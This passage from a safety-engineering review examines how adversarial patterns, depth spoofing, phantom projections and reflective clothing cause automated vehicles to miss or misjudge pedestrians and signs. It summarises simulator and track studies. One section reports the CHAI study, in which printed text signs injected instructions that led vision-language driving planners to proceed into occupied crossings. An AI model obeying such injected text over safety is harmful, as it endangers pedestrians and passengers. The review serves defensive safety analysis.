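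## Whether a missed detection becomes a collision

Even consecutive misses lead to a collision only if they come at the wrong moment and nothing else in the car compensates for them. A second type of sensor may detect the woman's body, or the emergency braking system may use data that the pattern does not affect. In a car with driver assistance, the driver may also brake.

### Stopping distance

Suppose the car approaches at 40 km/h on a dry road, takes 0.5 seconds to go from a detection to full braking, and then slows down at 7 m/s². Its stopping distance is

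D = v·t + v²/(2a),

where v is the speed (11.1 m/s), t the delay and a the deceleration. The car covers 5.6 metres during the delay and 8.8 metres while braking, so it needs 14.4 metres. If the detector first finds the woman at a shorter distance d, but before the delay alone uses up the road, the car hits her at a speed of

√(v² − 2a(d − v·t)).

If a pattern hides a pedestrian until the car is 10 metres away, the car has 4.4 metres left for braking and hits her at 28 km/h.

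| Distance at which the detector finds her | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 14.4 m or more | The car stops in time |
| 12 m | 21 km/h |
| 10 m | 28 km/h |
| 8 m | 34 km/h |
| 5.6 m or less | 40 km/h |

A pattern with a much lower success rate can be more dangerous. During an approach from 40 metres at constant speed, one pattern hides the woman from 40 metres down to 15, which is 63% of the frames. The detector then finds her with just enough road left for the car to stop. Another pattern hides her only between 20 and 10 metres, which is 25% of the frames. If the car brakes only when it has to, and the tracker has dropped her by then, the car hits her at 28 km/h.

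Stopping distance also depends on the road surface. With the friction coefficient of 0.3 that Feifel and colleagues assumed, the same car needs about 26.5 metres to stop, and the pattern that was harmless on the dry road leads to an impact at about 30 km/h.

### Trackers, stop signs and T-shirts

Trackers often add an object to their list after the detector has found it in H consecutive frames and delete it after R consecutive misses. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives H = 4 and R = 6 for Apollo, Baidu's driving platform. If an adversarial pattern makes the detector miss a person in each frame independently with probability q, the chance of six misses in six given frames, enough to remove the person from Apollo's list, is q⁶. That is 1.6% when q is 0.5 and 53% when q is 0.9.

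Wang and colleagues tested whether published attacks would make a car break a traffic rule. They printed stop signs with patterns from earlier work on four detectors and filmed them from the road, from 45 metres down to 4. They divided this range into nine distance bands and measured how often the detector found the sign in each. In a driving simulator, they deleted correct detections at random to match the measured rates and passed the rest to a tracker, Apollo's planner and a standard controller. The simulated car made ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph. It never ran past a stop line, although the most effective pattern had an average success rate of 71%.

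That average is misleading because the pattern was meant for YOLOv2, which did not find even a clean stop sign beyond 20 metres. Five of the nine bands therefore counted as almost complete successes for the pattern, although YOLOv2 would have missed the sign without it. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 found the patterned sign slightly more often than the clean one. Another pattern hid its sign from YOLOv3 at a distance, but the detector still found it in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. The car needed about 15 metres to brake from 30 mph, so the sign was always on its list in time to stop.

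How hard the car braked also affected the result. In a test at 35 mph with Apollo's tracking rules, a pattern against YOLOv5 caused violations in 20% of runs when the car braked gently (3.4 m/s²) and in none when it braked hard (6 m/s²). Ignoring the delay, a car braking gently has to start 36 metres before the line, and the pattern hid the sign in at least 96% of frames beyond 30 metres. A car braking hard can wait until 20 metres, and the pattern hid the sign in at most 12% of frames between 15 and 25 metres.

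Wang and colleagues then redesigned the patterns to account for the car's approach. An object of height L at distance D appears s = f·L/D pixels tall, where f is the focal length in pixels. A car moving at constant speed therefore records frames at each size in proportion to 1/s², so small sizes are the most common. Earlier designers had trained their patterns on all sizes equally. Wang and colleagues weighted each size by how often it occurs during an approach and trained only on distances between the braking distance and the farthest point at which the detector normally works. With the new patterns, the car ran past the stop line in about 70% of runs on average.

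The original finding of no effect on driving applies only to stop signs. In the same simulator, the researchers tested the T-shirt pattern of Xu and colleagues, which they added digitally to videos of pedestrians. The car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs with the original pattern and 82% with a redesigned one, averaged over three detectors and three speeds. The results for YOLOv5 at 25 mph (40 km/h) are close to the calculation above.

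| Pattern on the T-shirt | Success at 10–15 m | Success at 15–20 m | Success at 35–40 m | Average over nine bands | Collisions at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% | 37% | 92% | 53% | 0 of 10 runs |
| Redesigned | 62% | 75% | 64% | 56% | 7 of 10 runs |

The redesign hardly changed the average success rate. It made the pattern less effective at long range but much more effective between 10 and 20 metres, which was enough to cause collisions. The absolute collision rates are less certain because the comparison included no runs with a plain T-shirt. YOLOv2 had a 100% collision rate at 30 and 35 mph with both patterns, but some of those collisions may have happened because it detects people too late regardless of their clothes.

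### Emergency braking and the driver

Adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking often run in the same car. Whether emergency braking can correct a cruise control error depends on where it gets its data. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*. They used OpenPilot, software that owners can add to more than 300 car models to control speed and steering. In a simulator, OpenPilot drove at 50 mph towards slower cars in six motorway scenarios, such as a car cutting in or a car ahead stopping suddenly.

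The researchers altered the network's output by amounts that earlier work had measured with patches, rather than putting a patch into the simulated scene. One attack made the car ahead seem up to 38 metres farther away, another bent the intended path as a patch on the road surface would, and a third combined the two. The researchers tested each setting of the safety functions in 360 runs, 120 for each attack. The table gives the share of accidents prevented.

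| Active safety functions | Distance attack | Steering attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency braking on the attacked data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Emergency braking on an independent sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Driver | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Driver and command check | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Driver, command check and braking on attacked data | 51% | 47% | 50% |
| Driver, command check and braking on an independent sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |

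Emergency braking fails on the attacked data because the attack adds to the measured distance, so the brake overestimates the time to collision. The simulated brake calculates this time by dividing the distance to the car ahead by the closing speed. It starts braking when the result falls below v/3.8 seconds, where v is the car's own speed in metres per second. At 50 mph the threshold is 5.9 seconds. If the car is closing at 20 mph on a vehicle 18 metres ahead, the true time to collision is 2.0 seconds. With 38 metres added to the distance, the brake calculates 6.3 seconds and does not engage.

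The 100% for an independent sensor partly reflects the set-up, because Chen and colleagues assumed that this sensor was secure and always supplied correct data. The sensor was also measuring the distance to a car. A radar gets a much weaker echo from a pedestrian, so the figure is an upper limit for the crossing. The comparison with 19% still matters for a safety case, because an emergency brake that uses the same camera network as the rest of the system offers little protection against an attack on that network and cannot count as a separate safeguard.

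The simulated driver reacted 2.5 seconds after a collision warning, unexpected acceleration or a following distance of less than a car's length. Shortening the reaction time to 1 second raised the share of prevented accidents in the distance attack only from 40% to 53%. With the 2.5-second delay, the driver braked in just 66% of these runs, so the cue often came too late or not at all. The 40% figure is somewhat doubtful because the outcomes reported for the driver alone add up to only 92%.

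Adding safety functions sometimes reduced the share of accidents prevented. Against the combined attack, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but the driver with a command check and emergency braking prevented only 50 to 52%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the emergency brake, which overrode the driver even when steering would have worked better. Their figures suggest that the command check, which blocks extreme acceleration and braking commands, also contributed. The driver with only the command check prevented 38% of accidents, and adding emergency braking raised that share.

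OpenPilot also crashed in 12 of 120 runs without an attack. Ten of these crashes happened when the car ahead stopped suddenly. Some accidents in the attacked runs would therefore probably have happened anyway.

### Radar, lidar and the rule that combines them

Many automated vehicles combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The pattern changes the colours of the woman's jacket but not the shape of her body, so a lidar should still receive reflections from her. Whether the car brakes in response depends on how it combines the data from its sensors.

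*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, distinguishes early from late fusion. In early fusion, a network merges raw data or simple features from all sensors before detecting objects. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and a rule compares the results, for example by checking whether the lidar and camera bounding boxes overlap.

In late fusion, the effect of an attack depends on the rule for combining the sensors' detections. Suppose, for illustration, that the camera misses 2% of nearby pedestrians and the lidar 5%, independently of each other. If either sensor can make the car brake, the car misses only 0.1%. A perfect attack on the camera raises this to 5%, which is fifty times worse but still far from a complete failure. If both sensors must agree, the car misses 6.9% in normal driving and 100% under attack. Manufacturers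 still have a reason to require agreement, because a car that brakes whenever either sensor reports something will also brake for false detections from either one.

With early fusion, no explicit rule determines whether a missed detection becomes a collision, because the network has learned how much weight to give each sensor. An intact lidar doesn't guarantee safe driving with such a network. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked only the cameras of two driving agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, which combine camera and lidar data in one network and output driving commands or a path. The agents drove a busy 1,130-metre route in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The test was closed-loop, meaning that the agents' outputs moved the car, so an error changed the camera images that followed.

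The researchers simulated the blur that sound waves can cause by disturbing a camera's stabiliser and the coloured stripes that electromagnetic interference can cause. They also tested faint digital noise that creates ghost objects. They measured the result with a driving score, the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for each offence. Hitting a pedestrian halves the score. Blur in every frame reduced Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.13 and Interfuser's from 74 to 1.5. Blur in every eleventh frame, about twice a second, still reduced Transfuser's score to 36. With the stronger version of the digital noise in every frame, Interfuser completed the route with a score of 50, which corresponds to one collision with a pedestrian.

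Other results were erratic. Strong interference in every fourth frame left Transfuser with a score of 100, while the same interference in every eleventh frame reduced it to 21.6. Interfuser scored 74 without an attack because it stopped so often that it ran out of time, and it reached 100 in three of the nine tests with interference. On one short route, a few chance encounters can decide the score, so only the largest differences are reliable. The attacks also degraded the whole image, whereas a jacket changes only a small part of it.

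There is little evidence on attacks designed with fusion in mind. Khan and colleagues found only seven studies that attacked fused perception, and some of those manipulated a single sensor. One used objects that interfered with camera, lidar and radar at the same time. Khan and colleagues also criticise the common practice of demonstrating an attack on one sensor and recommending fusion as the remedy without testing it. A manufacturer that cites fusion as its defence would be making the same untested assumption unless it attacked its own system.

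Khan and colleagues also tested their own attack, which adds a nonexistent pedestrian. They pasted a picture of a pedestrian into a camera image and put matching points into the lidar data. The model detected a pedestrian with a score of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the scene. They present this as a defeat of fusion, but they used PointPillars, which they describe in their background section as a lidar method, so the false lidar points may have been enough without the picture. Hiding a real person from lidar is a different problem because the attacker has to remove or disguise reflections instead of adding them.

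### Detecting an attack while driving

A car could also check its camera images for signs of an attack and slow down or stop when it finds them. Sahu and colleagues built a detector for these signs, also called AD². It compares images from three cameras with overlapping views, and it compares each set of images with the previous set. The idea is that interference often makes the views disagree or the scene change abruptly. A small network then labels the latest images as normal or as one of the three attacks.

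AD² made no mistakes on 4,450 test samples from a route it had not been trained on. An older detector, CyberDet, reached 98% accuracy with about twenty times as many parameters. However, AD² had seen examples of all three attacks during training. Two methods that learned only from normal images recognised the blur but missed the digital noise completely, which suggests that a detector may miss an attack that is absent from its training data.

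A printed jacket is probably such a case. It looks much the same across neighbouring cameras and from one frame to the next, so there is little inconsistency to find. Sahu and colleagues did not test printed patterns, and they acknowledge assuming an attacker who knows nothing about the detector.

The false alarm rate is also uncertain. AD² raised no false alarms in 1,780 normal samples, but with a sample of that size the true rate could still be as high as about 0.17%, or about 120 false alarms an hour at 20 frames per second. If the car made an emergency stop each time, the stops would themselves be a hazard. Sahu and colleagues leave the car's response to an alarm for future work.

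### When the car finds the person and still goes wrong

A car must locate a pedestrian as well as detect them. Stereo cameras estimate distance from how far an object shifts between two images. If the cameras are a distance B apart and have a focal length of f pixels, an object that shifts by d pixels is f·B/d away. With B at 12 centimetres and f at 1,000 pixels, an object 10 metres away shifts by 12 pixels. If that object has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, the software may match a stripe in one image with its neighbour in the other and get a shift of 8 or 16 pixels, which puts the object at 15 or 7.5 metres.

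Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used this effect deliberately. Using simple repeating patterns and no machine learning, they made obstacles appear to a commercial stereo camera up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than they were. They also evaluated two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks and a model that combines stereo images with lidar. In a real driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving framework, and the attack was feasible in CARLA simulations at up to 40 km/h.

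The demonstrated hazard is unnecessary braking, which can cause a rear-end collision. The opposite error, failing to brake when needed, would be worse at the crossing. If the car placed the woman 20 metres too far away when she was 14 metres ahead, it would not brake yet, even though the detector had drawn a perfect box around her.

University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, says the effect can also occur naturally, for example with the regular bars of a fence, and that this makes it "a safety problem". Because a fence, unlike a computed patch, can fool the system without anyone intending it, SOTIF engineers would have to consider repeating patterns even if they excluded all attacks. The team's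 proposed defence recognises ambiguous matches and suppresses the wrong depth, which should help against both projected and naturally occurring patterns.

Errors can also arise after perception. Some experimental systems use a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text as input and produces text, to decide what the car should do. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) attacked one such system, DriveLM, by adding signs with readable instructions to the scene. DriveLM prompts the model with a series of questions about six camera images and then has it choose an action. In one scene with pedestrians on a crossing, the model chose to brake. With a sign added, it chose to turn left, even though it had identified the pedestrians still crossing. Its output described the turn as consistent with the traffic signal.

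The wording and appearance of the sign both matter. In another scene, signs reading "Go Onward" and "Proceed" had no effect, but "Proceed" worked after its colours were changed. Burbano and colleagues therefore used one language model to suggest phrases and an optimiser to choose among phrases and colours, with access only to the target model's answers. On images not used to design the signs, GPT-4o chose the action the attacker wanted in 82% of cases, compared with 2% without a sign. InternVL2.5, a smaller open model, did so in 51% of cases with a sign and 33% without one. The researchers attribute the difference between the models to GPT-4o's better reading, so more capable models may not be safer against such signs.

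In these driving tests, DriveLM was given still images of real streets with the signs inserted digitally, so no car moved. The researchers also printed signs for a test with a small robot car whose path was blocked by another robot. Given photographs from the robot car's camera, GPT-4o chose to proceed in 88% of cases with the sign on the obstacle and 93% with the sign beside it, compared with 4% without a sign. In one case, it followed the sign even though its explanation included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision. The only closed-loop test used a simulated drone, which landed on an unsafe roof in 92% of runs.

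Ignoring all text would be a poor defence, because a car has to obey a road worker who holds up a sign. Burbano and colleagues argue that the system has to assess whether an instruction fits the situation. An ordinary emergency brake without a language model would not be affected by the text, and it might stop the car even if the planner's command was to proceed.

A hazard analysis confined to the detector starts from a missed detection and estimates how often it occurs. It would rate the 71% stop-sign pattern as a serious hazard, although the simulated car obeyed the sign in every run. It would miss the depth attack and the text signs, because the detector works correctly in both. An analysis that starts from the car's behaviour, such as failing to brake for a person in its path or entering an occupied crossing, can trace the failure back to the detector, the distance estimate, the tracker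 or the planner. It also produces a more useful requirement for the detector, such as that a pedestrian must be on the car's list of objects before the last point at which the car can stop.

### What simulation cannot establish

Simulation lets researchers repeat a crash hundreds of times and switch one safeguard on or off, which they could not do with real pedestrians. But each of the driving simulations above relies on an assumption for some part of the chain between the printed pattern and the collision. Wang and colleagues measured detection on film and then removed detections at random. Real misses tend to come in clusters, since a fold or an angle that hides the wearer in one frame is usually still there in the next. A tracker bridges clustered misses less easily than scattered ones, so the simulated collision rates could be too low. Chen and colleagues took the size of their simulated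 errors from earlier studies, and their simulated driver follows fixed rules that a tired or distracted person would not.

Khan and colleagues explain that common simulators were built to develop driving functions rather than to test attacks. These simulators do not model in detail how a laser pulse spreads, how a camera sensor saturates or how weather weakens a projected pattern. Only 15 of the 48 studies in their review included real-world tests, and even fewer covered different weather and lighting.

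Small numbers of runs add further uncertainty. If a car passes ten simulated runs without a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. More runs would reduce this uncertainty, but only for the simulated world. They would not show whether the simulated detector behaves like the one in a production car, or how often people will wear or put up such a pattern. Khan and colleagues recommend controlled tests on closed tracks and hardware-in-the-loop tests, which connect real vehicle components to a simulated environment. These tests could show whether the simulated detector matches the production one, but not how often people will use the patterns.

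## Tests on cars on sale and events on public roads

In tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, high-visibility clothing stopped some cars on sale from braking for a pedestrian, although nobody designed the clothing for that purpose. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) summarises the tests for the public, and Kidd and Spivey (2025) describe the method in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*.

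### Reflective clothing and emergency braking

Kidd and Spivey tested three 2023 models, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. In each run, the car approached a crossing at 40 km/h in the dark while an adult dummy moved across its path. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, black clothes with a reflective running jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips 3 cm wide on the limbs and major joints. Road workers' clothing has strips in a similar arrangement, and their movement helps human drivers recognise a walking person.

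The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of 55 runs, the Mazda in 88% of 59 and the Subaru in 2% of 53 (one run). The next table gives the average speed reduction before impact for the Honda and the Mazda with low beams. The US government recommends 20 lux of lighting at crossings.

| Clothing | Honda, unlit | Honda, 10 lux | Honda, 20 lux | Mazda, unlit | Mazda, 10 lux | Mazda, 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
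| Black | 0% | 9% | 39% | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| White | 0% | 95% | 62% | 38% | 33% | 32% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% | 0% | 0% | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| Reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The effect of the strips is clearest at 20 lux. The Mazda slowed from 40 km/h to about 6 km/h for the dummy in black, but did not slow at all when the same clothes had strips on them. The strips cannot have worsened the Honda's result on the unlit road, because it did not brake for plain black clothes either.

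The collision rates are less informative than the table because they include every contact, however gentle. The Mazda hit the dummy slightly more often than the Honda, although the Mazda slowed by 41% on average and the Honda by only 22%. The rates also depend on the mix of clothing and lighting, and on a rule that ended the runs in a condition early once the car had clearly failed or succeeded, so they are not estimates of how often these cars would hit people in traffic.

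All three cars had cameras, and two also had radar. Kidd and Spivey do not say which two, but at least one must have been the Honda or the Mazda. So at least one car with both sensors drove into the dummy with strips without slowing, which supports the earlier point that a second sensor helps only if the car can brake in response to what that sensor detects.

Nobody outside the manufacturers knows why the strips had this effect. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have detected separate bright segments instead of a whole person, and that the detection algorithms may be "too brittle" to handle variations in people's appearance. They also note that real safety clothing has its strips on fluorescent fabric, which might preserve the human outline.

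For its *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025), the American motoring association AAA tested four newer cars at the same speed with a dummy in a full high-visibility outfit of the highest US class: a Honda Accord, a Toyota Camry, a Chevrolet Malibu and a Tesla Model 3. By day, the cars avoided the dummy in the outfit 95% of the time. At night, the effect of the outfit ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, depending on the car. Night-time performance had otherwise improved, with the cars avoiding 60% of collisions, up from none in AAA's 2019 test.

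A garment like this is a SOTIF matter, because no component has failed and no one has attacked the system. Headlights shining on reflective strips are the triggering condition, and the detector's difficulty with them is the functional insufficiency. A manufacturer can foresee the exposure, because people wear such clothing to be seen on roads at night. According to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, an article on the tests, vehicles struck and killed an average of 23 roadside assistance workers a year in the United States from 2020 to 2024. The article does not link these deaths to emergency braking systems, but they show that these workers are close to traffic.

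The standard test would not have revealed the problem. The CR-V was rated "advanced", the second-best of IIHS's night-time ratings, in a test whose dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey warn that fixed requirements for dummies may encourage manufacturers to design their systems for the dummy. A safety case that relies on such a rating therefore needs separate evidence of how well the car detects pedestrians in other clothes.

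### The same garment, chosen to cause harm

Suppose someone who wants the woman at the crossing to be hurt gives her a black tracksuit with reflective strips, knowing which car usually passes at that hour. Once the headlights reach her, everything happens as it would if she had bought the tracksuit herself. The detector has the same weakness in both cases, and the same improvement to it would save her.

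The estimate of how often this happens does change, because an attacker can pick the conditions, so it can't be based on counts of people who wear reflective strips at night. The Honda slowed by 22% on average across all clothes and lighting levels, but anyone who has read the IIHS results can choose a combination in which it didn't slow at all, without knowing anything about neural networks.

For reflective strips, intent undermines the risk estimate but doesn't change the remedy. Training the detector on people in reflective clothing protects both road workers and the woman in the tracksuit. The same training may not work against a computed pattern, as the test with the upside-down poster suggested.

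### Phantom pedestrians

An attacker can also make a car react to a pedestrian who is not there. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) projected the image of a person onto a road, and a Tesla Model X on Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, braked for it. They use the term "phantom" for a depthless image that a car treats as a real object. They also hid a stop sign in a video advertisement on a digital billboard, and the Tesla stopped in the middle of the road. A projected road sign caused the Mobileye 630, a camera-based driver assistance unit, to issue false notifications.

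Accounts differ on how brief the images could be. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) gives 0.42 seconds for the Tesla and 0.125 seconds for the Mobileye unit, but the project page of Nassi and colleagues gives 0.125 seconds for the stop sign that halted the Tesla. Tesla has since replaced the hardware used in the experiments, so the results are evidence of how production cars behaved in 2020, not how current ones do.

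The researchers believe the Tesla followed a "better safe than sorry" policy. Its radar and ultrasonic sensors did not detect the projected person, but the camera did, and the car braked anyway. A car that braked only when its sensors agreed would have ignored the phantom, but would also miss more real pedestrians.

As a remedy, Nassi and colleagues trained four small networks to classify detected objects in the camera image as real or phantom. The networks use the object's light, context, surface and depth, and another step combines their outputs. The researchers report a true positive rate of 99.4% with no false positives. For pedestrians, the dangerous error would be classifying a real person as a phantom, and a manufacturer would need far more evidence on that error than on missed phantoms.

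Cars can also detect signs and signals that aren't there without any attacker. *bAdvertisement* (2022) shows a Tesla mistaking a Burger King sign for a stop sign and the moon for a yellow traffic light. The researchers then caused a similar error on purpose. They hid a road sign in a printed advertisement of the kind that buses carry, and the Mobileye 630 detected it as a real sign. Their experiments indicated that this unit ignored an object's colour and surroundings. Engineers would have to correct the same weakness to stop the car from misreading restaurant signs.

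### Published sign attacks on four commercial cars

Phantoms require no access to the car's network, but they involve no optimised pattern. The evidence on how optimised patterns affect cars on sale concerns traffic signs. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that signs carrying these patterns consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving conditions, and claimed to be the first demonstration of its kind. It left open whether other cars would respond the same way.

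Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They agreed with the manufacturers not to identify the cars exactly, so they say only that the four are among five named models from Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai. They rebuilt three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from the detector and had previously worked on networks other than the one used to compute them. They computed each attack on two substitute networks, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and put the stickers on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. They then drove each car past the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, three times per combination. They counted an attack as successful if the car did not display the sign to the driver when it should have.

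| Car | Sign | Runs in which the attack hid the sign | Car remembers a detected sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 18 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 6 of 18 (33%) | Yes |
| C2 | Speed limit | 0 of 18 | Yes |
| C3 | Speed limit | 0 of 18 | Yes |
| C4 | Speed limit | 0 of 18 | Yes |

The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for transfer between research networks. All six successes came from two combinations of attack and substitute network, each of which worked in all three runs. One combination used an attack that had transferred in only 18.9% of cases in its original paper. The attack with the best published transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on every car. Published transfer rates were therefore almost no help in predicting which attack would defeat which car.

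Wang and colleagues think the low rate is partly due to how some cars remember signs. They showed each parked car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and then drove the car past where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. These cars store a sign's type and position once they detect it, and forget it only after passing that position. An ordinary tracker forgets an object within about three seconds.

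This memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and a pattern has a 90% chance of hiding the sign each time. The attack's average success rate is 90%, but a car with this memory needs to detect the sign only once, so the chance of hiding it for the whole approach is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. A fake sign needs to fool the car only once, so even if it has just a 10% chance each time, the car will display it in 65% of approaches. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results in this way, some attacks with published success rates of about 50 to 90% had rates of 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the network.

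However, memory cannot explain the differences between the four cars. C1 lacked it and resisted every attack, while C2 had it and was the only car that an attack defeated. Something else in C1 must have protected it, perhaps a network unlike the two substitutes.

The slow approach also favoured the cars, because it gave them more opportunities to detect the sign once and store it. A car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign at 5 mph, but only 4.5 seconds at 25 mph. The small number of runs adds uncertainty, since an attack that fails in all three runs could still have a true success rate of up to 63% at the 95% confidence level.

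Memory of earlier detections is less useful for pedestrians than for signs. A sign's stored position remains correct because the sign doesn't move, but a person walking at 5 km/h moves 1.4 metres in a second. A car that kept every pedestrian's stored position until it had passed the spot would brake for people who had already reached the pavement. A production car would therefore have to discard the position of a hidden pedestrian sooner than that of a hidden sign. Wang and colleagues tested only signs, so the low success rates of their attacks are not evidence that the cars would detect a person in a patterned jacket.

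### Interference on public roads

A search of news reports up to late 2026 found no case in which someone used a computed pattern against a car in traffic. The academic literature seems to lack an example too. Even Gupta and Passerone's 2026 survey of attacks illustrates the stakes with two accidents, a fatal Tesla crash in Florida and a self-driving Uber's collision with a pedestrian in Arizona. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) proposes four levels for rating how concrete a threat to a vehicle's AI is, from theoretical research to a vulnerability that someone has exploited in practice, and computed patterns are not known to have reached the fourth.

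People have interfered with robotaxis in simpler ways, however. In the summer of 2023, an anonymous activist group called Safe Street Rebel protested against the expansion of robotaxi services in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on the cars' bonnets. Taylor (2023), in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*, describes the group's video demonstrating the method. Urban@UW's *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars* (2023) reports that a car with a cone on it stayed still until somebody removed the cone, and attributes dozens of such incidents to the group. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* adds that neither Waymo nor Cruise answered questions about why a cone disables their cars.

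Other people block cars by standing in front of them. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) reports the account of a passenger in San Francisco whose car did not move for six minutes while a man punched its windows. Waymo's support staff told the three passengers to stay inside and did not drive the car away remotely. The car drove off by itself once the man had stepped far enough back.

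Police in Denver linked one man to at least 30 attacks on Waymo cars in the autumn of 2026. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that he blocked the cars with his own car and with traffic cones, then threw eggs at them. Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times* puts the cleaning cost at about $2,000. The district attorney's office said that without damage it did not believe a crime had occurred, though it was still collecting evidence.

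Nothing in these reports suggests that the cars failed to detect a person or a cone. The attackers relied on the cars detecting them and refusing to move, so a pattern that made a person invisible to the car would not have helped them. The incidents therefore provide little evidence of how well computed patterns would work, but they show that some people are willing to interfere with automated cars repeatedly, in public and without much fear of the consequences. They also present safety engineers with a different hazard, because a car that stops for people as its designers intended can trap its passengers.

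### How a crafted attack could go unnoticed

Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a driver, according to Stumpf. The absence of reports that anyone attacked them with adversarial patterns over that distance is evidence that such attacks are rare, but only to the extent that somebody would have recognised one.

A passer-by would probably notice nothing after a failed attack, because the car would brake normally. A successful attack on a car with driver assistance might look like driver inattention, because the driver is responsible for braking and the emergency system is only a backup. Investigators would find a working camera, intact software and a pedestrian whom the car did not detect. The IIHS tests show that such failures are ordinary at night. Even on a test track, with the car, the dummy and the clothes at hand, the institute could not say why the strips caused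 two systems to fail. An investigator would first have to suspect the pedestrian's jacket, and would then need the recorded images and access to the manufacturer's detection network to find out whether the jacket's pattern had caused the failure.

False braking is just as hard to trace. Nassi and colleagues point out that a projected phantom leaves no physical evidence at the scene. A member of the team says in a Wired report, reproduced in part by Machine Learning Times' *Split-Second 'Phantom' Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot*, that people whose car suddenly reacts "won't understand why". Some physical patterns are also hard to notice. Gupta and Passerone describe a road patch that looks like ordinary dirt and steers a car out of its lane. They also describe reflective patches for traffic signs that have an effect only when headlights shine on them at night, so somebody who inspected the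 sign the next morning might see nothing wrong.

### The objection that simpler means exist

Gilmer, a researcher at Google, and his co-authors doubted early on that anyone would bother with such attacks. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) considers an attacker who wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction with a stop sign. Computing a subtle pattern takes effort and expertise, and the pattern may not work on the car's network. Knocking the sign over takes neither effort nor expertise, works at every angle and in any light, and already happens. The attacker could also put a bag over the sign.

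Signs blow over in storms, some junctions lack a sign that they should have, and some pedestrians wear T-shirts with road signs printed on them. A self-driving car has to handle all of this safely, whether or not anyone attacks it. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubt that a sign classifier should give up accuracy on ordinary signs to resist tiny, deliberate changes. They mainly criticise research on defences against such changes. A printed jacket is a much larger change, but the question of whether an attacker would choose it still applies.

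For pedestrians the objection is at least as strong. The equivalent of knocking over the sign is wearing black clothes on an unlit road, and the Honda with its low beams did not slow at all for black clothes. Someone who wants to injure a pedestrian can also drive into them, without having to persuade them to wear a particular jacket and cross at the right moment. *MobilBye* (2019) similarly questioned whether manipulating driver assistance requires attacks on sign recognition that depend on detailed knowledge of the system, and tested camera spoofing on a Mobileye unit instead.

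One reply is that a crafted attack is easier to deny. Gilmer and colleagues concede that a less noticeable attack may give the attacker more deniability and may stay in use longer before anyone detects it, though they consider this an advantage and not a necessity. A fallen stop sign is obvious to the next driver, and a crew can put it back up within hours. The value of deniability depends on the harm. The man in Denver did not need it, because he faced no charges even though the police had pictures of him and details of his car. Someone who planned to kill a pedestrian would face a much more serious investigation and could gain more from a collision that looks like a fault in the car.

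Another reply is that one pattern may work on many cars. A fallen sign affects only one junction and endangers human drivers too, whereas anyone can print a pattern from a file and use it wherever the vulnerable cars drive. In the test on commercial cars, the two successful attacks worked on one model and one type of sign, so an attacker could not count on a pattern working across manufacturers. But every car of the same model with the same software probably shares the weakness, and a popular model sells in large numbers. A manufacturer should therefore treat a successful pattern as a defect of the whole model line, which it may have to correct in every car at once.

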